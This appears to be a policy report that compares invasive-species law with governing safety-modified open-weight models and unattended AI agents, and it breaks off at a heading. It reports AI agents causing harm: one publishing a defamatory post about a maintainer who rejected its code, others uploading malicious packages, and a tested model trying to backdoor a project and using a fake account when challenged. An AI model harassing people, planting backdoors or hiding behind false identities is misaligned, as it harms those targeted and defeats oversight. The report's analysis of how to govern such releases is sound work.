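# Governing many small releasers of modified AI models and agents: lessons from invasive-species law

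## Why many small releases are hard to govern

Invasive species are organisms that people have moved outside their native range and that do harm where they end up. The oldest national law against them in the United States dates from 1900, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Species*, and lets the government prohibit the import and some shipment of wildlife it has officially named as harmful. Much of the difficulty with such laws is that the people they have to reach are numerous, hard to detect and often merely careless. One example is the Burmese python, a large constricting snake from southeastern Asia that is now invasive in southern Florida. American dealers imported more than 127,000 live ones between the late 1970s and 1994. Florida Extension, a public advisory service, explains why some owners release them. A hatchling costs as little as $20 at a reptile show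 but grows from 50 centimetres to about 2.4 metres within a year, and some owners who can neither handle the snake nor find anyone to take it let it go.

Florida's wild python population most plausibly began when a fairly small number of pets were released in the mangroves of Everglades National Park, near Flamingo, some time before 1985, according to *Burmese pythons in Florida* (Guzy, Falk and colleagues, 2023). Nobody has identified the owners. Hurricane Andrew, which could have freed snakes from the buildings of breeders and importers in 1992, is a less likely source. A population that began after 1990 would have needed 100 to 1,000 founders or unrealistically high survival among young snakes, and the places and dates of later captures do not match an escape from those buildings. The low genetic diversity of the Florida snakes also suggests few founders. Other owners may have added to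 the population later. Around Naples, in the southwest, researchers have caught pythons with a maze-like pattern that breeders brought to the pet trade in 1989, and there is no record of that pattern in the southeast.

A car killed a python on the park's northern boundary in 1979. The first two confirmed finds inside the park, one of them a hatchling, came in December 1995. People took each snake for an isolated escape until 2000, when biologists recognised a breeding population. By then, the releases that mattered most were at least fifteen years old. The snakes are very hard to see. When researchers put ten radio-tagged pythons in an outdoor enclosure of 31 by 25 metres, searchers on foot had less than a 1% chance of spotting any given one. By 2019–2021 the snakes occupied roughly 29,900 square kilometres, and the USGS's *Can invasive pythons be eradicated?* rates the odds of eradicating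 a reptile that has spread so widely as very low.

People who alter AI models and publish them, or who leave AI programs running online, may pose a similar problem. AI governance has mostly focused on powerful, closed, high-profile models trained on large computing clusters that regulators can track. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that small, hidden, decentralised and open models increasingly undermine that approach. Scholars and commentators have already made the comparison with invasive species. Stone and Stone (2025), in *Python Hunting*, compare the Everglades snakes to abandoned machines under AI control, and DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) compares the rush to deploy language models to Australia's import of cane toads, which were meant to eat beetles.

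### Terms

A release puts an organism, model or agent beyond its holder's control. The releaser is the person or firm that does this, on purpose or by neglect. The White House's *Executive Order 13751* (2016) similarly defines the "introduction" of a species to include escape as well as deliberate placement. A vector is the route or carrier by which a species travels, such as a ship, the pet trade or a boat trailer.

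Most released animals die without consequence. Establishment is the point at which a released species sustains itself in the wild. IPBES's *Glossary*, from the intergovernmental scientific body on biodiversity, contrasts established species with "casual" ones, which last only as long as people keep introducing more. Propagule pressure is the number of releases and the number of individuals in each. (A propagule is any living material, from a seed or egg to a grown animal, that is or can become a mature organism.)

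An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Training the original model is expensive, but someone can train it further, often alone and at low cost, to make a new version called a fine-tune. Some people do this to produce a safety-modified model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Others weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that this can happen when well-meaning users fine-tune a model for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

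A host site is a website that stores models and distributes them to the public; Hugging Face is the main one. An autonomous agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little or no supervision. Its operator is the person or firm that starts it.

A model is established once copies of it will persist whatever the first uploader does. The word "release" fits agents a little less well, because an operator who leaves an agent unattended has stopped controlling it in practice but can usually still shut it down.

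### The arithmetic of many releases

The basic formula comes from the study of ballast water, the water that ships carry for stability and discharge in port along with whatever is living in it. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* derives it for individual organisms, and the algebra is the same for releases. Suppose each release has a probability p of founding a lasting population. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If there are N releases, and the fate of each is independent of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one establishes is what remains:

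P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This example assumes that p = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand for each release, and that 5,000 owners would release a pet if no law stopped them. Both figures are made up for illustration. For contrast, the last column shows a harm that grows by the same amount with each release, as litter does.

| Owners who obey the law | Releases left | Chance of at least one establishment | Harm left if it adds up release by release |
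|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 90% | 500 | 39% | 10% |
| 99% | 50 | 5% | 1% |

A littering law with 90% compliance is very successful, but the same compliance with a law against releasing snakes still leaves about a two-in-five chance that the law fails in its purpose. Reducing that risk to below 1% would require 99.8% compliance, or no more than ten releases out of 5,000.

The compliance percentage is also a poor guide to risk, because the risk depends on how many releases remain. With 50,000 would-be releasers, 90% compliance would have left 5,000 releases and a 99.3% chance of establishment, hardly better than having no law. More hopefully, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N, so halving the danger of each release does about as much good as halving the number of releases.

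The weakest part of the simple formula is its assumption that releases succeed or fail independently. A lone python may never find a mate, so its prospects depend on who else has released one nearby and when. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. It makes the risk follow an S-shaped curve, staying low when few animals are released and then climbing steeply. A law that thins releases out until the animals rarely meet therefore works better than the formula predicts. Clustered releases have the opposite effect. The National Academies point out that the closer together small releases are in space and time, the more they behave like one large release, which is more likely to succeed.

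The formula also uses the same p for every release, but compliance is unlikely to be random, because careful people obey first. Suppose the tenth of people who ignore the law carry five times the average risk, because they release more animals or choose better habitat for them. The remaining 500 releases would then have a 92% chance of establishing a population, compared with 39% in the table.

Field data support the view that larger introductions establish more often, with some dispute about small numbers. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 56 studies and found this pattern in every subset of the data they examined. In the 11 experimental studies with raw results, each tenfold increase in the number of individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. The critical range was 10 to 100 individuals, so they conclude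 that managers must reduce releases "essentially into single figures" to have some confidence of preventing establishment, and that only complete exclusion guarantees safety.

Historical bird introductions show that even a very small release can be enough to establish a population, which is bad news for regulators. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (2019) reports that 18 of 67 releases of two birds succeeded, and that releases of ten did no better, at 4 of 17. Most of that comparison falls below the range where Cassey and colleagues found that numbers matter most, so it does little to contradict their curve.

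### Which pattern fits models and agents

A published model resembles the python case, but is worse. Any number of strangers can copy a single upload, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that advanced AI capabilities spread within days to a few months of becoming public. So for a model that people want, p is far higher than one in a thousand. If p is one in ten, again purely for illustration, the 50 releases that remain after 99% compliance still give a 99.5% chance that at least one persists. A rule that acts only on the number of uploads would therefore need almost perfect compliance to prevent this.

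This pessimistic reading needs some qualification. Plenty of uploads presumably attract nobody, and a file that nobody has downloaded disappears when its uploader deletes it. Even an established model, copied to ten thousand hard drives, does no harm until someone runs it, and much of the harm then grows with the number of users. If a safety-modified model becomes harder to find, fewer casual users will misuse it, even though existing copies can't be recalled. The threshold matters most for harm that one determined person could do on a large scale, because that person needs only one surviving copy.

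An agent that stops when someone switches off its server resembles a casual species in the IPBES glossary, because such agents are present only as long as people keep starting new ones. If they send fraudulent messages or abuse accounts, the damage adds up agent by agent, as it does with litter. Getting nine in ten operators to supervise their agents therefore removes about nine-tenths of the damage, provided the remaining operators are no worse than average, so even imperfect enforcement is very useful. It is less useful if an agent can copy itself to machines its operator does not control, since switching off the first server would no longer end it. The same is true if a single agent can do something large and irreversible, because one failure is then enough to cause the harm, whether or not the agent survives.

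### What corresponds to what

The comparison is easiest to judge piece by piece.

| Invasive species | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A model and its fine-tunes | A species changes slowly; one person can alter and rename a model cheaply |
| Pet owner who lets a snake go | Uploader of a modified model, or operator of an unattended agent | The owner gives up the snake; the uploader keeps the original |
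| Pet trade, ship or boat trailer | Downloads, reposts and direct file sharing | A file crosses a border without any cargo for customs to open |
| Port | Host site | A file can travel without passing through any host site |
| Self-sustaining wild population | Copies that persist whatever the first uploader does | Snakes breed; people do most of the copying of models |
| Casual species | Agent that stops with its server | An operator can switch off an agent far more easily than a keeper can recapture a snake |

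Ports matter a great deal for enforcing wildlife law because pet keepers are so scattered. *Integrated Analysis of Species Invasion Under the Telecoupling Framework* (Klemann and Liu, 2026) cites a count of 4.7 million American homes with pet reptiles in 2010 and notes that private breeders and keepers are hard to quantify. But every legal wildlife shipment into or out of the United States has to pass through one of 18 designated ports. Hosting sites are the closest equivalent for AI models, though no customs law requires a file to pass through one.

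The difference from invasive species that most favours AI governance is that models do not breed. Even if no pet owner in Florida ever released or lost another python, the Everglades population would keep growing. A model file spreads mostly because people copy, repost and run it. A law can address each of those acts, even after the model has become established.

Models are harder to contain than animals because they are easier to copy. A python breeder needs eggs, food and months of waiting, and a smuggler has to get a live animal past an inspector. A copy of a model costs next to nothing, is identical to the original, and can serve a user in Florida just as well from a computer abroad. Invasive-species law also relies heavily on geography. Executive Order 13751 defines an invasive species with regard to a particular ecosystem, and the Burmese python, invasive in Florida, is a declining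 native animal in parts of Asia. Geography gives little help with models, which have no native range to which anyone could confine them.

Species are also fairly stable. An inspector with a photograph can recognise a Burmese python from its blotches and the spearhead mark on its head, even though taxonomists still argue over whether it is a separate species or a subspecies of the Indian python. Its descendants will look much the same in twenty years. A fine-tuned model, however, can differ from its parent model in ways that no one can tell from the file name, and its maker can change the name as well.

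Model releases also differ from pet releases in their purpose. A pet owner who leaves a snake in a swamp is getting rid of it, and the release benefits nobody there. People who publish a modified model usually mean others to use it, and many such models are useful. Özcan and colleagues, who want stricter conditions on the most advanced releases, still credit open-weight models with speeding up research and widening access to powerful tools, though they concede that direct evidence of the economic benefit is thin. A regulator can aim for fewer than ten releases of a harmful snake, or none, and the restrictions mainly hurt dealers and hobbyists. The same target for modified models as a class would mean stopping nearly all publication, including that of useful models.

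## Who releases modified models and unattended agents

Nobody has a good count of private reptile keepers in the United States, and it is hard to enforce a rule against people nobody can list. People who publish modified AI models are much easier to count. In September 2025, a keyword search of Hugging Face found about 1,300 accounts with safety-modified language models, and twenty of those accounts supplied most of the downloads. Agent operators are hard to count, like reptile keepers, and there could be hundreds of thousands of them. In the best-documented case of harm by a privately run agent, nobody found the operator, who eventually came forward anonymously.

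### Where modified models come from

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws on records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) put the total above 2 million later that year. Most of these models have hardly any users. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work for Hugging Face, had the site's complete download history and counted no more than one download per user per day. The 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of downloads, and the other million or so accounted for the remaining 2.4%.

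Many models are adaptations of other models. Laufer and colleagues traced the parentage that uploaders record. In one of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a family tree five generations deep. Only five of the eighteen models made directly from it were fine-tunes. The other thirteen were quantized versions, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on weaker computers. A long list of descendants therefore doesn't mean that many people have changed how a model behaves. Uploaders also change the licences, which tend to become more permissive further down a family tree, sometimes in ways that depart from the original licence. A developer's safety conditions may therefore be dropped from later licences.

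Many people adapt models, but most of them start from models published by a few firms. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainline language models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations, up from 1% in January 2024. These figures exclude adaptations with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for home computers.

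### Counting safety-modified models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unrestricted". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each), or about 0.4% of everything on the site. Together they had been downloaded 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular, unmodified Qwen model.

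To check the labels, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests, such as for criminal instructions or election disinformation, to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The control group was small, and one model in it, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The 20 modified models weren't a random sample, because the selection favoured large and recent models within each family. But the gap is wide, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar one with different requests in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Compliance was 69% among 84 models that they had classed as uncensored and 23% among 22 others.

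Model size made little difference in Sokhansanj's test. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion. A rule that covered only large models would miss many models that people can run at home.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Their count is higher than the previous estimate, but it covers a broader category because it includes any model without adequate safeguards, even if it never had any. One is the original Mistral 7B, which a French company released without moderation and which had about 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in their set, and most of those ten are developers' own releases.

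Only 1,916 of the models, or 16.5%, carried a Hugging Face notice that they were not for all audiences. At the time, Hugging Face acted against such models only when users reported them. A third of the models had also spread to other hosting platforms, so Hugging Face could not have withdrawn those on its own.

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. New tools let people with little expertise use the technique. NPR's 6,000 isn't directly comparable with Sokhansanj's 8,608, which covers every technique. Lin and colleagues also found that monthly uploads of uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw the growth slow in mid-2025, perhaps because developers were publishing fewer notable new models for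 people to modify. NPR's two figures are too far apart in time to show whether the slowdown lasted.

A separate group of people releases modified image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) identified almost 35,000 models intended to produce pictures of real, identifiable people. Of these, 34,439 were on Civitai, a site popular with makers of image models, where they had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The count runs to December 2024, before Civitai banned such models. Of about 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no suggestion that the women had consented. Not everyone depicted on Civitai was a public figure, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. These models aren't safety-modified in the strict sense, because their makers add a person's likeness rather than remove a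 refusal, but they too are mostly small adaptations that a private person can make on a home computer.

### How few accounts do most of the distributing

| | Safety-modified language models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | Models of real people on Civitai, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8,608 | 34,439 |
| Accounts that published them | 1,303 | 2,804 |
| Models from the most prolific account | 1,593 (18.5%) | 975 (2.8%) |
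| Downloads | 43.1 million | 14.9 million |

The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads of safety-modified language models, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%, according to the body of Sokhansanj's paper. The abstract understates this concentration by attributing over 60% of downloads to "the top 5% of providers". The figures in the body must be the right ones, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top twenty.

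The largest account, mradermacher, received 21.5% of all the downloads and seems to belong to one person. Sokhansanj thinks that several other large accounts also belong to individuals or small groups who routinely convert and host models. These accounts may not have altered the models' behaviour. More than half of the repositories contain files in a format designed for home computers, and a person who repackages a model this way may have more influence on how many people run it than the person who removed its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of such intermediaries across Hugging Face. They are more like dealers in the pet trade than breeders.

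If Hugging Face closed the twenty largest accounts and nobody took their place, downloads would fall by 86%, and casual misuse would presumably fall substantially too. But 3,961 repositories from nearly 1,300 other accounts would remain, along with every copy already downloaded. Closing the largest accounts could therefore reduce harm that grows with the number of users, but it would not prevent establishment. Even the 86% is optimistic, because repackaging is fairly easy and someone else would probably start doing it.

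The deepfake uploaders are less concentrated at the top but have a similar long tail. About half of them, 1,397 people, uploaded one model each, or only 4% of the total. The other half averaged more than 23 each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active developers could help to reduce the uploads, and a host that ignored the one-time uploaders would miss only that 4%. The people depicted by those models could still be harmed, since one model is enough to produce any number of fake images of someone.

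The owners of these public accounts are often anonymous. Sokhansanj tried to identify the person behind one well-known account and found only a tentative match in British company records. A host site can close an account without knowing who owns it, but a court can't fine the owner until someone identifies them.

### What keyword searches and download counts can show

A keyword search finds models whose uploaders say they removed the safeguards, but misses those whose uploaders don't mention it. It also picks up some models with their safeguards intact, because terms such as "roleplay", which was on Sokhansanj's list, can describe those too. Lin and colleagues tried the keyword method on 2,436 models that they had already labelled, half with safeguards and half without. It classified 74% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method, which infers a model's status from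 its description, parent models and training data, scored almost 99%, but it also depends on what uploaders choose to record.

Neither method is likely to find people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because their descriptions wouldn't indicate it. These people most closely resemble the careless pet owner, and nobody knows how many there are.

Uploaders can also change their labels to suit the rules. At the time of the Oxford count, Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Only 77 of the 34,439 models were tagged "nude", but 4,998 were tagged "sexy", and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders obscured the purpose of their models to stay within the site's terms. If a ban relied on keywords, uploaders would probably remove the keywords sooner than the models.

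Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand note that bots, automated software tests and repeat downloads inflate them, especially for small models. The counts can also be far too low, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to many customers. Sokhansanj had to use the public counter, without the corrections that Longpre and colleagues could make, and had no figures for 837 repositories. The counts are still reasonable for comparing accounts on the same site if the distortions affect those accounts about equally.

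Download counts don't measure what people do with a model. A model on someone's own computer works without an internet connection, and NPR notes that its developer can't see what the user asks it. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. For instance, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building.

### Agents left running

No public catalogue lists agents the way Hugging Face lists models. The best starting point is OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer, which became popular in early 2026. By February it had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Not all of its users will have left an agent unattended, but part of the appeal was that they could start one and come back a week later to see what it had done.

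That post is an account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required that a human who understood the change be involved. The agent then searched the web for information about him and published its own post of about 1,100 words, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented some invented details as fact.

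Shambaugh tried to find out who was responsible. A follow-up on The Shamblog describes how a reader helped reconstruct the agent's activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. The nonstop activity was good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it did not show whose program it was. Shambaugh publicly asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether theirs was responsible.

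The operator came forward about six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Their explanation appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints a later post by Shambaugh. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator supervised it very little. When it mentioned a comment from another developer, the operator typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

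Nobody can verify much of this. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted without instructions at 75%, that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had written the post while posing as an AI at 5%. The episode ended when Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and its GitHub account went quiet. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

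GitHub could have stopped most of what the agent was doing in public by closing the account, even without knowing who ran it, because the proposed code, the comments and the blog post all went through GitHub. Shambaugh argues that no central party could have shut the agent down, but that is true only of the AI companies, since the operator could have switched to another model.

Other agents that caused trouble in 2026 belonged to large AI developers. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attributed the flood to agents running inside OpenAI. They relied on traces in the packages, hundreds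 of which had "oai" in their names and fifteen of which gave "oai" as the author. These labels are suggestive but not conclusive, because anyone could have typed them. The activity also overlapped with that of agents that had edited a German wiki. Closing registrations stopped the flood, but the agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

Anthropic has also had incidents. During testing, its Claude Mythos 5 model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor into a real open-source project and used a fake second account when someone challenged it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In another case, the company disclosed that a model had uploaded a malicious package, and outsiders had to work out which one. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, credits a volunteer known as Boyd, from an online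 group that looks for traces of unsupervised agents.

Large developers are easier to identify because they keep records, their names turn up in the evidence, and they sometimes disclose incidents themselves. A private operator who says nothing may never appear in any record, so we can't conclude from these cases that large developers cause most of the trouble. There doesn't seem to be a well-known tally of incidents either. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

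All of the harm in these cases came from agents that somebody was running. An agent that copied itself to a computer outside its operator's control would need a model to run on, either an open-weight one it brought along or a commercial one it could pay for or steal access to. The RubyGems agents opened large numbers of accounts, which may look like self-copying from outside, but an agent with many accounts still stops when its operator stops it, as the agent MJ Rathbun apparently did.

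### Careless, anonymous and malicious releasers

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun is a good example of a careless releaser. The operator said they meant no harm, and the agent's written instructions were fairly tame. These included having strong opinions and not backing down. Someone who unknowingly weakens a model's safeguards is careless too, but more forgivably, because the change is hard to see. Both might well have behaved differently if someone had warned them or if their software had required more supervision by default.

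Most people who publish safety-modified models do so deliberately, since they announce what they have done. Many of them aren't malicious. Security researchers use such models, and a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre told NPR that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one popular modification tool told NPR that a very small group of companies should not decide what an AI may say, and was working to keep the tool available in case host sites removed the models. Warnings won't change the mind of someone who publishes on principle, and a ban might only move them to another site.

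Malicious people are easier to find among the users of modified models than among the publishers. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, along with 52 web applications built on such models, some for writing malicious code. Malicious users mostly search host sites for models that somebody else has made. An escaped python does the same damage whatever its owner intended. Similarly, an uploader's motives are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because the harm depends on who downloads it.

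Anonymity is separate from motive. The operator who did not intend to attack anyone stayed anonymous, and so do many hobbyists who convert models for home computers. For regulators, the important difference is between anonymous uploaders and anonymous operators. An uploader needs an account on a host site for people to find the model, and the host can close that account. An operator may rely on several model providers and any number of websites, each of which has access to only part of the agent's activity.

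## Banning harmful kinds by name

A government that can't identify the people who release harmful animals can still ban the animals. Inspectors then need to recognise only the species, not work out who will keep the animal or how carefully. The main American law of this kind is the injurious-wildlife provision of the Lacey Act, the 1900 statute that opened this report. None of the 288 species that the government listed before they were established in the country has become established since. But many of those were probably animals that hardly anyone wanted to import, and the law has worked less well for popular ones. For example, the government did not list the Burmese python until 2012, twelve years after biologists recognised a breeding population in the Everglades.

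AI models are harder to ban by name than species, because anyone who has a model can alter it slightly and call it something else. Recent British and European measures against harmful AI tools mostly avoid this problem by banning tools according to their purpose, such as making sexual images of children.

### How a species gets onto the list

Congress named a few animals in the statute, including the zebra mussel and the bighead carp. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets the Secretary of the Interior add other wild mammals, birds, fish, molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and reptiles by regulation, which is called an injurious-species listing. The Secretary must find that the species is injurious to people, to agriculture, horticulture or forestry, or to wildlife. The law does not cover plants or insects, even harmful ones.

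The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can list a species as injurious before it does any damage in the United States. The Service's *Injurious Wildlife* sets out the steps. An outsider can petition for a listing, or the Service can start an evaluation on its own. It may first ask the public for biological and economic information. It then considers how likely the species is to survive, establish and spread, what it would do to habitats, people and industries, and whether anyone could control or eradicate it. It also considers evidence that the species is less harmful than it looks. If the Service still favours a listing, it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and expert reviewers, and issues a final rule that responds to them.

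The law sets no deadline for listing a species, and the time taken varies widely. Alexander's (2013) briefing for Congress, *Injurious Species Listings Under the Lacey Act*, compares several cases. The Service listed snakeheads, a family of predatory fish, ten weeks after proposing to do so in July 2002. A petition against several Asian carp reached the Service that October and took five years. The petition against the Burmese python arrived in June 2006, and the final rule came out in January 2012. Alexander thinks something other than the procedure delayed the carp, because the snakeheads went through the same procedure so quickly. Catfish farmers found carp useful and the pet trade sold pythons, so both listings threatened existing businesses.

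In emergencies, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can act faster by issuing an interim rule, which takes effect without a prior round of public comment. In 2013, scientists identified a fungus, Bsal, that was killing salamanders in Europe. The Service cannot list a fungus, but its *Peer Review Plan* explains that it can list animals that carry one. On 13 January 2016, it published an interim rule against 20 genera of salamanders. The ban took effect fifteen days later, so even the faster route took more than two years from the discovery of the fungus. The Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Salamanders Due to Risk of Salamander Chytrid Fungus* (2025) made the rule final nine years later and added 16 more genera.

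### What a listing bars

Nobody may import a listed species, or ship it between certain parts of the United States, without a permit. Offenders face up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $5,000, or $10,000 for an organisation. The importer must also pay to export or destroy the animals. Whether someone may keep a listed snake at home depends on state law.

The Service grants permits only for zoological, educational, medical or scientific purposes. The permit holder must keep the animals in double escape-proof containment, report any escape, and get further permission before moving them somewhere new. These conditions never expire, and they apply to all the animals' descendants.

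For years, the Service also treated the Act as a ban on moving listed animals from one state to another. Reptile breeders sued, and in April 2017 a federal appeals court agreed with them. The Act prohibits shipment between the continental United States, the District of Columbia, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and US possessions. Judge Srinivasan (2017), in *United States Association of Reptile Keepers, Inc. v. Zinke*, reasoned that this covers a journey from one of these places to another, but not a journey within one of them. Similarly, canceling all flights between California cities and New York wouldn't stop people from flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The 49 continental states, which include Alaska, count as one place, so the Act doesn't prohibit shipping a listed snake from one of those states to another.

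Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a breeder can legally drive a reticulated python from Virginia to Maryland, but not through Washington, D.C. Someone taking one to Alaska can't drive through Canada, because re-entering the United States would be an import. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service predicted in *Implementation of the D.C. Circuit Court Decision* that the ruling would significantly reduce the federal government's ability to stop listed animals from spreading within the continental states.

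A separate part of the Lacey Act fills some of the gap by making it a federal offence to trade across state lines in illegally imported wildlife, or in wildlife sold or transported in breach of state law. A state that bans a snake can therefore get federal help against sellers elsewhere, but a state that doesn't want a ban gives its neighbours no such protection.

Listing works poorly against animals that nobody means to carry. Congress listed the zebra mussel in 1990, and Alexander judges that this did nothing to slow it, probably because no one had ever imported it on purpose. It arrived in ballast water and spread to new lakes on boat hulls. But the listing caused trouble for a Texas water district. A redrawn state boundary had left part of its Lake Texoma pumping station in Oklahoma, and in 2010 the Service warned that pumping the lake's mussel-infested water into Texas would break the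 law. Congress passed an exemption two years later. Under a list of banned models, a business could likewise break the law by fine-tuning a model for customer service and weakening its safeguards without noticing.

### Two verdicts on the same list

In 2007, Fowler, Lodge and Hsia, then at the University of Notre Dame, concluded that the Lacey Act had failed. The Michigan State University Extension's *The Lacey Act failed to keep Asian carp out* summarises their findings. Half of the species or groups of species listed under the Act were already in the United States when the government listed them, and most of those kept spreading.

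*The unsung success of injurious wildlife listing under the Lacey Act* (Jewell and Fuller, 2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It looked at the 307 species that the government had listed for invasiveness rather than disease or other reasons. Jewell coordinates the listing programme at the Fish and Wildlife Service, so the study is partly a self-assessment.

| | Fowler, Lodge and Hsia | Jewell and Fuller |
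|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Taxa; a whole family can count once | Species; a family of 118 counts as 118 |
| Listed late | Half were already present | 19 of 307 (6%) were already established |
| What happened to those | Most kept spreading | All remain established; about a third reached other states |
| Conclusion | Revise or replace the Act | Listing before establishment is very effective |

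The choice between counting species and counting list entries explains much of the disagreement. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's current table of listed animals has 41 entries for the 307 species. Four entries cover 259 of those species (84%): the walking catfishes (118 species), the fruit bats (65), the snakeheads (57) and the mongooses and their relatives (19). At most 19 of the 259 were listed late, so at least 240 of the 288 successes come from these four entries. The 19 late species could account for as many as 19 of the 41 entries (46%), close to the half that Fowler and colleagues found on an earlier, shorter list. "Present" is also a looser test than "established", because an animal in a pet shop counts as present.

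A harder problem with the figure of 288 is that nobody knows how many of those species would have become established without a listing. In 2016, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service added ten fish and a crayfish. Its *11 Freshwater Species* (2016) noted that there was little or no American trade in any of them. Listing them then was sensible because it cost almost nothing, but the low trade also means that few people were importing them anyway.

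The formula from the first section helps show how much a perfect record proves. Suppose each of the 288 species had a one-in-a-thousand chance of establishing by now if the government had done nothing. The chance that none would have established is then (1 − 0.001)^288, or 75%, so a perfect record would be likely even without a law. If each species had a one-in-a-hundred chance, that probability would be only 5.5%, and a perfect record would be much stronger evidence that the listing worked. One in a hundred seems plausible for a snake that people sell as a pet, but far too high for most of the walking catfishes. The calculation also assumes that the species' chances are independent, which is wrong for related species with the same habits and the same few buyers.

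Jewell and Fuller accept that other factors may have helped. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious list curbs spread of harmful wildlife and diseases they can transmit* adds that making an import illegal immediately discourages the market for it. That is probably right, so it is useful to look at animals that had a market. Reptile breeders, for example, went to court over reticulated pythons and green anacondas. But because the breeders won, people can still breed those snakes in one continental state and ship them to another, so the snakes only test an import ban under which domestic trade continues.

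The salamanders listed in 2016 are the best test, but the 288 doesn't include them. The Service's table gives 785 listed species. Subtracting the 242 in the salmon family and the 236 salamanders, which the Service listed as carriers of disease, leaves exactly 307. Jewell and Fuller's method makes little sense for the salamanders, because several of the listed genera are native to the United States. The relevant measure is whether the fungus has arrived there, and as of January 2025 nobody had found it.

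Here, federal import records also provide direct evidence that the ban changed what people did. Trade in the listed genera had averaged about 255,000 live animals a year and was already declining, but it dropped to 1,058 in 2016 and stayed below 200 a year from 2017 to 2021, nearly all for science. Imports of other amphibians rose in the same period, so a general slump doesn't explain the fall. The records don't capture smuggling. Still, such a large drop in an existing trade is stronger evidence for listing than the absence of a hundred catfish, which may never have had buyers.

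In 2016, the Service had no evidence that frogs could carry the fungus, and it left them out of the salamander ban. Researchers have since found that some can, but the 16 genera added to the ban in 2025 are all salamanders. Americans still import more than two million live frogs a year from groups with at least one known carrier.

Some listings come too late to be worth keeping. Congress banned English sparrows and starlings in 1900, when both were already breeding in the country. It took them off the list in 1960 because they had spread everywhere and nobody knew how to control them.

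### Barring everything unless it is on the list

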